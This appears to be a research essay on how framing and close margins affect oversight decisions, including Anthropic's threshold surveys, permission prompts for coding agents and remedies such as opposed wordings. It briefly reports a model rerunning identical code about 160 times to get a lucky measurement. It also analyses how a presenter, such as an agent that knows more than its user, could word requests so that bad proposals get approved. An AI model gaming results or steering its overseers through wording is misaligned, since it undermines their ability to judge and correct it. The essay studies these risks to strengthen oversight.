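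METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to measure. If AI systems ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still accelerate dramatically. An employee could then correctly answer that the model cannot replace a researcher, even though the danger the threshold is meant to detect already exists.

For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how much each person had used the model. It also wanted respondents to be able to choose either an option for a chance below 1% or any percentage they liked. It suggested also tracking measures outside the survey, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but the review was published without redactions.

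### What could have changed the answers

No experiment shows that framing caused the five employees to change their answers. The survey's title and table label cannot explain the change, because the employees had already seen both when they answered yes. At most, that wording could have reduced the number of initial yes answers.

The average framing effect in Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis was 0.31 standard deviations. If the survey's wording made everyone that much less inclined to say yes, a neutral survey would have produced about seven yes answers out of 16 instead of five. An experiment would need roughly 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so Anthropic could not have measured the effect with a sample anywhere near 16.

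The follow-up is a more likely cause of the change, but it did more than redescribe the same facts. Anthropic may have explained what it meant by the threshold, which would have been new information to anyone who had misunderstood the question. An employee who then changed a yes to a no would have been correcting a mistake. Mowshowitz is more suspicious and wonders whether the five were in effect reminded how important it was not to answer yes. He had only Anthropic's published account, and METR, which saw more, did not share his suspicion.

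Talking only with the employees who answered yes introduces a bias, even if the conversations are entirely fair. Suppose three of the 16 employees really think replacement is likely, and each employee has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, five employees will answer yes, 2.4 of them genuinely and 2.6 by mistake. If the company clears up the misunderstandings among those five, 2.4 yes answers remain. It misses the other 0.6 employees who think replacement is likely but mistakenly answered no. Contacting all 16 would give the correct total of three.

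The bias is small in this example, but it is always in the same direction, because following up only on yes answers can lower their number but never raise it.

### The survey for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time published the answers without following up with participants. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also have fallen after a clarifying conversation.

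| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 of 16 | 1 of 18 |
| Likely, or a 50% chance, within three months | 3 of 16 | 4 of 18 |
| Both answers together | 31% | 28% |
| After follow-up | 0 of 16 | No follow-up |

The first answers to the two surveys were almost the same, although comparing Anthropic's headline result of 0 of 16 with the later 5 of 18 would suggest a sharp shift in opinion inside the company. The similarity is odd because Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap in capability over Opus 4.6. The samples are far too small to show that opinion did not change, but the similarity fits METR's doubt that employees' estimates closely track a model's abilities.

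The four people who gave a 50% chance were exactly at the earlier survey's cutoff. A slight change in any of their estimates would have decided whether that person was counted as thinking replacement likely or unlikely.

The survey mattered less by then, because Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy with a different threshold for automated research. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. An employee who believed that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher could still agree that it fell short of the new threshold.

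Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold mainly from everyday experience with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, based on conversations with employees and the company's research, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing employees, especially senior ones. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished speeding up a piece of code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try for a lucky measurement.

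Anthropic also measured whether its models were improving faster than before. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which past model the analysts took as the turning point, so that choice alone could put the result above or below a doubling. But the threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

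### Ruling in and ruling out

A company can add safeguards only if it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold, which is called *ruling in*, or add them unless it has proof that the model has not, which is called *ruling out*. The two approaches lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold:

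| Question | Cutoff | Answer at 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are we confident that it has crossed? | Above 90% | No | No new safeguards |
| Has it more likely than not crossed? | Above 50% | No | No new safeguards |
| Are we confident that it has not crossed? | Below 10% | No | New safeguards |

The overseer answers no each time, but the last question leads to the opposite decision, just as a change in the overseer's opinion could.

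The right cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing it if it has, and N the cost of unnecessary safeguards if it has not. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (M + N).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, as it was for the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. If a miss is nine times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, the cutoff is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%, which was the lowest option METR proposed for the survey.

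Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic asked employees whether it was likely that the model had crossed the threshold, then used their answers to rule that out. In his view, an employee's belief that there was a 10% chance was already a reason to apply the stricter rules. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 10%, they would all still have answered "unlikely".

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it was correct to release Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards, and found it reasonable to believe that the model was near the threshold but not yet over it. He quotes a harsher comment from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considered Anthropic's reliance on the survey to be against the spirit of its original policy. Barnett thought that policy would probably have required Anthropic to pause AI development for a time.

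A strict rule-out standard also causes problems when its tests are too easy. Once a model passes all of them, the company can no longer show that it is below the threshold, however far below it is. The stricter rules then apply whether or not the model is dangerous. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by writing the required report anyway, so less depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

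Some tests have separate cutoffs for ruling a model in and ruling it out. For one set of virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled a model out, one above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for further evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one of these tasks, and Anthropic described that as at the 80% threshold instead of treating the one-point gap as decisive.

Anthropic has also moved a cutoff without affecting a verdict. In another trial, biologists used a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and fewer critical errors in their plans indicated a more capable model. The company originally treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both cutoffs.

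### Later decisions about unclear thresholds

Since adopting its new policy in 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. It still has to say whether a model has crossed each one, and its answers have become less certain.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Threshold | Anthropic's position | How sure it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
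| February | Opus 4.6 | Automate an entry-level researcher | Not crossed | "Gray zone" |
| April | Mythos Preview | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Not crossed | Less confident than for any earlier model |
| June | Mythos 5 | Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as crossed | Difficult to say with full confidence |
| June | Mythos 5 | Replace the rare experts needed for new ones | Not crossed | Much less clear than for earlier models |
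| August | Models in the August Risk Report | Double the pace of AI progress | Not crossed | Less confident than before |

The two decisions from June used different defaults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes considerable doubt about both weapons thresholds. Anthropic could not be sure that the model was below the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as having crossed it. It was also unsure about the threshold for new weapons, but concluded that the model had not crossed it.

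The evidence on new weapons was mixed. In one exercise, small teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, and two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all three specialist teams. But the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, and every plan in a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios had critical gaps. Anthropic thought the model might now replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

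The wording of the threshold also changed between April and June. In April, it covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they make people more productive in general. It judged the model against a stricter interpretation and said it would probably revise the text. By June, the threshold required a model to substitute for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need.

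Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced groups significant help. April's wording would probably have covered that model if read literally, while June's did not. The June wording may well describe the real danger better, since almost any useful research tool could meet April's. But a reader who sees only "crossed" or "not crossed" cannot tell whether the models, the evidence or the definition changed.

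Here too, Anthropic did not rely on the verdict alone. The public version, Fable 5, passes requests for advanced biology research to an older model, and only vetted users can use those capabilities in Mythos 5.

Doubts about automated research continued into August. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded in its latest risk report that the pace of AI progress had not doubled, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, links the lower confidence to tests that had again become too easy for the models. It also notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

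Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points but doesn't change its conclusions. That would be a fault only if the objections were strong enough to raise the estimated risk past a cutoff.

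## How often approvals are close, and what a reversal costs

Anthropic called its margin on Opus 4.6 unclear and was less sure of several later threshold decisions. But a few published decisions from one company can't show how common close approvals are. To predict how often framing will reverse decisions, we need to know how far overseers' leanings are from the cutoff and how far a different description would move them. Researchers have rarely measured both in the same setting.

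### How the cases compare

Disability benefits in the United States are a good place to measure how often approvals are close. A computer program assigns nearly every application to whichever examiner is available next, so similar applicants get strict or lenient examiners by chance. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2012) used this to estimate that for 23% of applicants, the first examiner determined whether they received benefits, even after appeals. These applicants were between the 20th and 43rd percentiles of inferred severity. Applicants below that range would have failed with any examiner, and those above it would have succeeded.

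The 23% is the share of applicants who fall between the most lenient examiner's cutoff and the strictest examiner's. It reflects differences in strictness, not in how applicants were described, so a presenter who changes the description might be able to reverse more or fewer verdicts than that.

*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) measured how close an AI model's decisions were and how often a change in presentation altered them. The open model Qwen3-8B classified texts into one of 20 categories. It first scored each category alone, so that list order could not matter, and then chose from the whole list in two different orders. Reordering the list changed more than a third of the answers when the top category's probability had been below 0.8 in the separate scoring, and 7% when it had been at least 0.999. That probability was below 0.9 on about a quarter of the questions,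 which seem to account for roughly half of the changed answers. With only two categories, reordering changed about 5% of answers.

The table compares these studies with the earlier cases.

| What was decided | Evidence on margins | Evidence on framing shifts | Both measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which disease programme to choose (people) | None, since each person gave one answer | Support for the certain programme fell from 72% to 22% in 1981; later effects were usually smaller | No, only the shift |
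| Which disease programme to choose (Jev) | A probability with every answer | The gamble gained 34 points | Yes |
| Which of 20 categories fits a text (Qwen3-8B) | The probability of each category scored alone | Reordering changed 17–19% of answers | Yes |
| Who won 79 primary contests in New York City | Published vote counts | Being listed first added a median of 3.6 points in local contests | Yes |
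| Which conference papers to accept | Two committees disagreed about 23% | None | No, only margins |
| What to advise the FDA about a drug | About 5% of votes were tied or decided by one person | None | No, only margins |
| Who receives disability benefits | The first examiner decided the outcome for 23% | None | No, only margins |
| Whether a coding agent may run a command | None, only a 97% approval rate | None for these prompts | No, neither |
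| Whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher | Five of 16 employees first answered yes, without giving probabilities | None | No, neither |

The percentages for margins are not comparable. Two conference committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but two randomly chosen examiners would disagree on far fewer than 23% of applicants, because that figure compares the strictest examiner with the most lenient and most pairs are closer together. If the examiners' cutoffs were spread evenly over the range, an average pair would disagree on about 8% of applicants.

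Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how many high-stakes approvals about AI are close. To make one, researchers would have to define "high-stakes" in advance and list every decision that fits, because the decisions that companies publish or critics dispute may be unusually close. Before giving a verdict, each overseer would have to record how strongly they lean toward approval and the cutoff for a yes. Researchers would then have to measure the framing shift by giving randomly chosen overseers different descriptions of the same facts, and measure the noise by repeating some descriptions unchanged.

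Measuring how often approvals are close also requires many decisions. If the share is about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 decisions. A large software company could collect that many decisions about agent permissions in an hour, but no AI company releases that many frontier models. For decisions about whole models, researchers would probably have to ask many overseers about the same few cases, which would show how close those cases were but not how common close cases are.

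### Why close disputes reach court

The cases that reach an overseer may be closer than average, because other people settle the clear ones first. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that when the likely verdict in a legal dispute is obvious, the two sides settle to save the cost of a trial, so the disputes that go to trial tend to be close.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. In the model, all disputes lie on a line, ordered by how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Neither side knows exactly where its case lies, so each estimates the case's position with some random error and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

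Suppose the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation below it. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the estimates are instead two and three standard deviations below the standard, the chances are 2.3% and 0.1%, a gap of only about 2 points. The estimates are equally far apart in both disputes, but the bell curve is highest at its centre, so the same distance covers more of the area under the curve near the standard. A framing shift changes more verdicts near the cutoff for the same reason.

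Now suppose the plaintiff would win £100,000, a trial would cost each side £15,000, and settling would cost nothing. In the close dispute, the plaintiff expects to gain £50,000 − £15,000 = £35,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects it to cost £16,000 + £15,000 = £31,000. The defendant won't offer as much as the plaintiff wants, so they go to trial. In the clear dispute, the plaintiff expects to lose money at trial and would accept any payment, while the defendant would pay up to about £15,100 to avoid one. They settle. In general, the two sides go to trial if

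plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / amount at stake,

where the costs are totals for both sides.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that plaintiffs will win about 50% of trials. As both sides estimate more accurately, they disagree enough to go to trial only in disputes very near the legal standard, and about half of those disputes fall on each side of it. The prediction should hold whatever the law says and however strong most claims are, provided both sides have the same amount at stake.

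The prediction has had modest support. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%. The economist Joel Waldfogel found win rates close to 50% where few disputes, such as 10%, went to trial, and far from 50% where many did. Siegelman and Waldfogel later tested the model on trial rates and win rates together in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), and it fitted four of six types of case. Priest and Klein had assumed that 99% of US disputes settle, which would bring real courts close to the theoretical limit. Later estimates are nearer two-thirds, because judges dispose of many other cases without a trial.

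The prediction also depends on what each side knows. If one side knows much more than the other, almost any win rate is possible. For example, a doctor may settle if he knows he made a mistake but insist on a trial if he knows he did not. In a study of medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files for errors. Of the claims where they found an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. This is strong evidence of selection, but the claims more likely to reach trial were the weak ones, and many of those may not have been close.

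High stakes can also bring clearer cases to court. In the example above, the two sides go to trial if their estimates differ by more than 30 points. If the plaintiff stood to win £1 million and the costs stayed the same, they would go to trial if their estimates differed by more than 3 points. Consistent with this, one study of US tax disputes found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial. A committee that reviews a company's most important AI decisions may therefore see some cases because they are close and others because a lot depends on them.

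### When software decides the clear cases

An organisation can make the same kind of selection on purpose by having software decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. The customer-service system in the Jev example does this by referring every request with a probability below 80%. If the person finds the same requests difficult, most of their decisions will be close.

In *learning to defer*, software learns which cases to pass to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to make predictions and a rejector to decide whether to use each prediction or ask the expert. The two learn together from examples of the expert's past decisions. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to ask when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

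This rule can leave close cases with the software. If the classifier is 70% likely to be right and the expert 95%, the software should refer the case to the expert, even though the expert would find it easy. If the classifier is 55% likely to be right and the expert 50%, the software should decide, even though the case is close for both. A well-trained system could therefore keep many of the cases in which the expert would be most easily swayed by framing, whereas a simple rule that refers everything the software is unsure about would pass them on.

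The benefit depends on how well the software predicts the expert. Its examples come from decisions the expert made after reading particular descriptions. If presenters start describing cases differently, the expert may become less accurate in ways those examples don't reflect. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes an extension of the method to several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary.

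The software also needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, scoring the categories separately showed which answers were uncertain. But when the model was given the full list, its average probability for its chosen answer was still 93% on the most uncertain questions, compared with 99.5% on the most certain. A system that asked a person whenever that probability fell below 80% would itself have answered most of the questions on which reordering the list was likely to change the answer.

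### When AI agents stop to ask

Coding agents similarly select which questions to put to the user. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops are requests for approval before an action. Most of the others are requests for information, such as test results, passwords or a clearer instruction.

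We expect many of the choices between approaches to be close, because an agent with a clear favourite has less reason to ask. But Anthropic did not measure how undecided the users were. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and some stops may have come from product features, such as a mode where the agent presents a plan first. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

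A system that asks about everything produces a different set of decisions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands. In the earlier example, where users were evenly torn about only 6% of prompts, a favourable framing shift of 0.2 added about five approvals per 1,000 prompts. If software approved the 940 routine commands automatically, the user would see only the 60 close ones. The shift would still add about five approvals, but they would be 8% of the user's decisions.

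Filtering could also increase the number of reversals. A person who sees 60 requests instead of 1,000 will probably read them more carefully, which should help them notice dangerous commands but also makes them more likely to be influenced by the agent's explanation. Filtering may well improve safety overall, since inattention seems to be the larger problem with permission prompts, but an organisation that introduces a filter should expect wording to matter more.

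Claude Code's auto mode is a filter of this kind, though it is not designed to find close cases. It blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that affect systems outside the user's own. The agent then usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. The requests that reach the user this way may be close cases, or they may be clearly dangerous actions for which the agent found no alternative.

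### Why a close reversal might cost very little

If a choice is close, both answers should be about equally good, so a reversal caused by framing seems to matter little. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin noticed the related paradox that choosing between two options gets harder as they become more evenly matched, even though the choice matters less. WLRN, a public radio station, recounts this from Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind*.

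The argument is correct under certain assumptions. Suppose the overseer's leaning is an accurate estimate of how much better approval would be than rejection, and the cutoff is 0. Approving a proposal with a leaning of −0.03 then loses only 0.03 on average. A favourable shift s reverses the proposals with leanings between −s and 0, and their average loss is s/2. If f is the density of proposals near the cutoff, the total loss is

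number reversed × average loss ≈ (f × s) × (s / 2) = f × s² / 2.

In the first section's example, 1,000 proposals had leanings spread evenly between −1 and +1, and a shift of 0.05 reversed 25 of them. The total loss from those reversals is 500 × 0.05² / 2 = 0.625. Approving all 500 proposals with positive leanings produces a gain of 250, so the reversals lose only a quarter of 1% of what the overseer could achieve.

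The loss grows with the square of the shift, so large shifts do disproportionate harm. A shift of 0.5 would reverse ten times as many decisions as a shift of 0.05, and the loss would be a hundred times as large, equal to a quarter of the possible gain.

### When the presenter knows which proposals are bad

The calculation assumes that the framing gives no information about a proposal's quality beyond what the overseer already knows. Suppose there are 100 proposals, 50 worth +100 each and 50 worth −100 each, and the overseer can't tell which are which. The average value is 0, so the overseer has no reason to prefer approval or rejection.

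| What the overseer approves | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half, at random | 25 on average | 25 on average | 0 on average |
| Everything | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the bad ones | 0 | 50 | −5,000 |
| Only the good ones | 50 | 0 | +5,000 |

If framing changes which proposals pass but is unrelated to their quality, the expected total remains 0, as Fredkin's paradox would suggest. If a presenter knows which proposals are bad and uses favourable wording to get only those approved, the total falls to −5,000. Each of the 50 approvals looks harmless to the overseer because the margin is zero.

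A well-intentioned presenter with the same knowledge could get only the good proposals approved, for a total of +5,000. The harm therefore depends on whose interests the presenter serves and how much more the presenter knows than the overseer. A coding agent that has read the files a command will delete may know much more than the user who sees only the command.

Framing can also do harm on average without any presenter intending it, because weak proposals get more work on their wording. A team with excellent test results can just report them, while a team with mediocre results may spend a week improving the wording. If the improved wording gets 20 good proposals and 30 bad ones approved, and each good one gains 100 while each bad one loses 100, the total is 20 × 100 − 30 × 100 = −1,000.

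A rational overseer who knew about this habit could treat polished wording as a warning. If the presenter polished only the bad proposals, the overseer would reject those and the total would return to at least 0. But the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people don't make this correction when they get no feedback on their decisions.

The example also shows why investigating is better than tossing a coin when the overseer can find out more. A perfect test of all 100 proposals would raise the total from 0 to 5,000, so it would be worth up to 50 per proposal. If 90% of the proposals were good, approving everything would be worth 80 per proposal, and a perfect test would add only 10. Investigation is worth the most when a case is close and the possible outcomes differ greatly.

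### Close to the wrong cutoff

A proposal can be near the cutoff an overseer uses but far from the one that would give the best results. Suppose missing a dangerous AI model would cost a company 900 units and adding unnecessary safeguards would cost it 100. The best cutoff for adding safeguards is then a 10% chance of danger. If the company uses 50% instead, a model with a 51% chance gets safeguards and one with a 49% chance doesn't, even though both are far above 10%.

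At 49%, leaving out the safeguards has an expected cost of 0.49 × 900 = 441, compared with 0.51 × 100 = 51 for adding them. A description that lowers the estimate by just two points, from 51% to 49%, therefore costs the company about 390. With the correct cutoff of 10%, the same description would not have changed the decision, and a reversal at 10% would have cost almost nothing.

A decision can also matter a great deal to the applicant when the arguments for and against approval are balanced. Maestas and colleagues estimate that, among the 23% of applicants whose outcome depended on the examiner, employment two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits, and average earnings $3,781 a year higher. The effect on employment ranged from zero for those with the most severe impairments to 50 percentage points for those with the least severe. An applicant who can't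 work and is denied benefits loses a great deal, however close the decision was.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

The leaning may also leave out the value of waiting. Suppose one of the 100 proposals is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and waiting would lose 10 but reveal which. The overseer could then approve the proposal only if it was good, so waiting is worth ½ × 100 − 10 = 40 on average. If approval is permanent, approving immediately is worth 0 on average. A description that persuades the overseer to approve immediately therefore loses 40 on average, even though the proposal's possible gain and loss looked evenly balanced.

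The result changes if the overseer can withdraw an approval. Suppose a bad proposal does only 10 of damage before someone notices and stops it. Approving at once is then worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45, slightly more than waiting. So a reversal towards approval does no harm here, and the overseer has little reason to worry about the wording.

Most actions by AI agents seem to be reversible. In a sample of 998,481 actions taken through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents, about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. An organisation could reasonably pay little attention to the framing of requests for actions that are easy to undo and concentrate on the small share that are not.

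Rejection can also be hard to undo. A person appealing a refusal of disability benefits must stay out of work in the meantime and may lose skills, making it harder to return. In such cases, rejecting now and looking again later is less cautious than it sounds, and a description that turns a yes into a no can do lasting damage.

### Many decisions pushed the same way

When framing is unrelated to quality, it doesn't change the expected total value of the approved proposals in the 100-proposal example, but it can make that total much riskier. Suppose each proposal has an even chance of being worth +100 or −100. The outcomes might be independent, or they might all depend on one fact, such as whether a monitoring tool used by all 100 proposals works. Without framing, the overseer approves about half of the proposals at random. If every proposal has a favourable description, the overseer approves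 them all. The table shows how far from 0 the total would typically be.

| Outcomes | Half approved at random | All approved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 700 | 1,000 |
| All depend on the same fact | about 5,000 | 10,000 |

Most of the gains and losses cancel out if the outcomes are independent, but not if the outcomes all depend on the monitoring tool. In that case, approving everything doubles the amount at risk.

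This matters most when a loss could be too large to recover from. Suppose a company could survive a loss of 5,000 but not one of 7,000. It would be almost certain to survive in three of the four situations in the table. In the fourth, where the overseer approves everything and all the proposals depend on the same tool, it would have a 50% chance of failing. The expected value of that policy is still 0, and no single approval would have looked like a serious mistake.

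AI overseers make this combination more likely, because a presenter can reuse wording that has already worked on the same model. If a hundred people each read a differently worded proposal, their decisions would probably vary more. Their approvals would be no more accurate on average, but a failure of the monitoring tool would affect only about half of the proposals instead of all of them.

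## Ways of asking that reduce reversals

An organisation can rarely stop presenters from choosing their words, but it can change how it asks for a decision. It can ask for a graded answer, word the question in two opposite ways, allow a third answer, raise the cutoff for approval, or take the choice of wording away from the presenter.

To compare these remedies, suppose an overseer's leanings on 1,000 neutrally described proposals are normally distributed around the cutoff with a standard deviation of 1. Favourable wording raises every leaning by 0.2, unfavourable wording lowers it by 0.2, and there is no noise. Presenters want approval, so they use the favourable wording if they can. The table counts a decision as wrong if it differs from the one the overseer would have made under the neutral description.

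| Rule | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer, presenter's wording | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposed wordings, approval only on two yeses | 0 | 0 | 159 |
| Deferral if the leaning is within 0.2 of the cutoff | 0 | 0 | 155 |
| Cutoff raised by 0.2 | 0 | 0, or 79 if the wording is neutral | 0 |
| Wording drawn at random | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A graded answer has no row because it is not yet a decision.

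### A graded answer

If an overseer gives one proposal 52% and another 95%, the organisation can see that a change of wording might have reversed the first approval, whereas two yeses would have looked the same. This is one reason METR wanted Anthropic's employees to be able to give any percentage.

Wording still affects the grade, and someone still has to turn the grade into an action. A manager who sets the cutoff after seeing the grades can often choose the outcome, so the organisation should set the cutoff in advance.

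In *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, about 2,000 people said whether an ethics board should approve a medical study, choosing from four answers between "definitely" and "definitely not". About 75% favoured approval, 20% answered "probably not" and only 4% "definitely not", so the scale revealed that most of the opposition was tentative. Changing the description of the study had no significant effect. Support was 76.8% with the new description and 74.3% with the traditional one for a leukaemia trial, and 72.9% and 77.7% respectively for a diabetes trial. But nobody in the experiment gave a plain yes or no, so we can't attribute the lack of a significant effect to the scale.

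The same confidence level can mean different things for different AI overseers. Lukassen and colleagues found that one decision model, Solar, averaged 90% confidence in its verdicts and was right 67% of the time, while another, D1, averaged 78% confidence and was right 75% of the time. A confidence cutoff that works for one would therefore be wrong for the other.

Asking for more detail can also make framing effects worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had language models give several estimates of a probability, either with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights increased the average error on framing problems by 2.05 percentage points and widened the gap between the two framings by 3.88 points. For the same set of answers, using the weights instead of ignoring them changed these figures by less than 0.1 points,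 so the request for weights had evidently changed the estimates themselves.

Lukassen and colleagues split one judgement into six questions, one for each criterion, such as accuracy or depth. At a given level of confidence, the odds that an irrelevant cue would flip a verdict fell by 21%. But the models' confidence also fell, which created more close cases, and the overall share of flipped verdicts hardly changed (11.3%, compared with 10.9% for a single question). Asking six questions cost two to six times as much as asking one.

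### Two opposed wordings

Under this rule, the organisation asks once with a favourable wording and once with an unfavourable one, and approves only if both answers are yes. In the example, 421 proposals get two yeses and 421 get two noes. The other 159, about 16%, have leanings within 0.2 of the cutoff and get one of each. These are all the proposals whose decision could be reversed by a change in wording, and the rule leaves them unresolved.

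Asking both the favourable and the unfavourable question helps only if the organisation treats split answers as unresolved. If it counts them as rejections, it wrongly rejects the 79 proposals with leanings between 0 and 0.2, and the favourable question adds nothing, because the unfavourable one alone would give the same verdicts. Asking only the unfavourable question would also require knowing which wording is unfavourable. *DeFrame (2026)* reports that language models were generally more vulnerable to negative framing on one set of tasks and to positive framing on another.

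The presenter should not control both versions. If the organisation rewrites the question but leaves the presenter's enthusiastic summary above it, the summary pushes the decision toward yes both times, and some proposals get two yeses they would not otherwise have had.

Noise makes split answers harder to interpret. If each answer also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 344 of the 1,000 proposals get split answers, but about 333 would get them even if the organisation asked the same question twice. The rule would then mostly detect random variation, so the organisation should also repeat one wording unchanged as a baseline.

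People remember their first answer, which may be why framing effects were smaller in Kühberger's review when each person saw both wordings. Two yeses from one person may therefore reflect a wish to be consistent more than a wide margin. Asking two people avoids this, but differences between them add noise.

Putting both versions into one description is quicker but does not necessarily balance them. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people chose between medical treatments after reading survival rates, mortality rates or both. Those who read survival rates, either alone or with mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who read only mortality rates.

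AI evaluators have no memory of the first question, so the rule is easier to apply to them. Lukassen and colleagues had eight decision models compare 439 pairs of answers in both orders. Depending on the model, the two verdicts agreed on 75% to 92% of the pairs, so requiring agreement would have left 8% to 25% undecided. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives a verdict on nearly every pair and cancels the effect of order. It doubles the cost, from about 4 to 8 US cents per 1,000 judgements for Jev. Averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for only one model. Such small changes are unsurprising if order mostly affects the verdict when the model has little idea which answer is better.

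Asking opposed questions works badly if the model ignores the negation. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models (2026)*, researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions. A model that understood the change would swap its probabilities for yes and no. Those from one decision model, LAYA-TD, barely moved, so its answers to the two questions contradicted each other on 98% of items, compared with 80% for a small general-purpose language model. A company that asked such a model both "Is this command safe?" and "Is it false that this command is safe?" would leave almost every command undecided. *FramingQA (2026)* uses pairs of plain and negated questions as a benchmark, and a company could run a similar check on its own model before adopting the rule.

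Neutral answer names such as "0" and "1" seem safer than "yes" and "no" when the answers have written definitions. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free (2026)* reports a test that swapped the names of the answers but left their definitions in place. Swapping "yes" and "no" flipped 32.5% of Jev's decisions, while swapping "0" and "1" flipped about 2%.

### Choices that survive every wording

The two-wording rule has a counterpart in economics, where researchers often infer what people want from what they choose. That inference fails if the choice depends on how the options are presented.

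*(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) treats a choice as depending on the set of alternatives, A, and a *frame*, f, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. In an approval request, A contains approval and rejection, and f is the wording. An ordinary model records only which alternatives a person would choose from A under at least one frame. The paper identifies conditions under which a consistent ranking of the alternatives can account for that record without reference to the frame.

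A record showing only that an overseer sometimes approves a proposal and sometimes rejects it leaves out important information. Suppose one proposal passes under only the most flattering of ten wordings, and another passes under nine of the ten. The record is the same for both. To tell them apart, an organisation has to keep the wording with each verdict.

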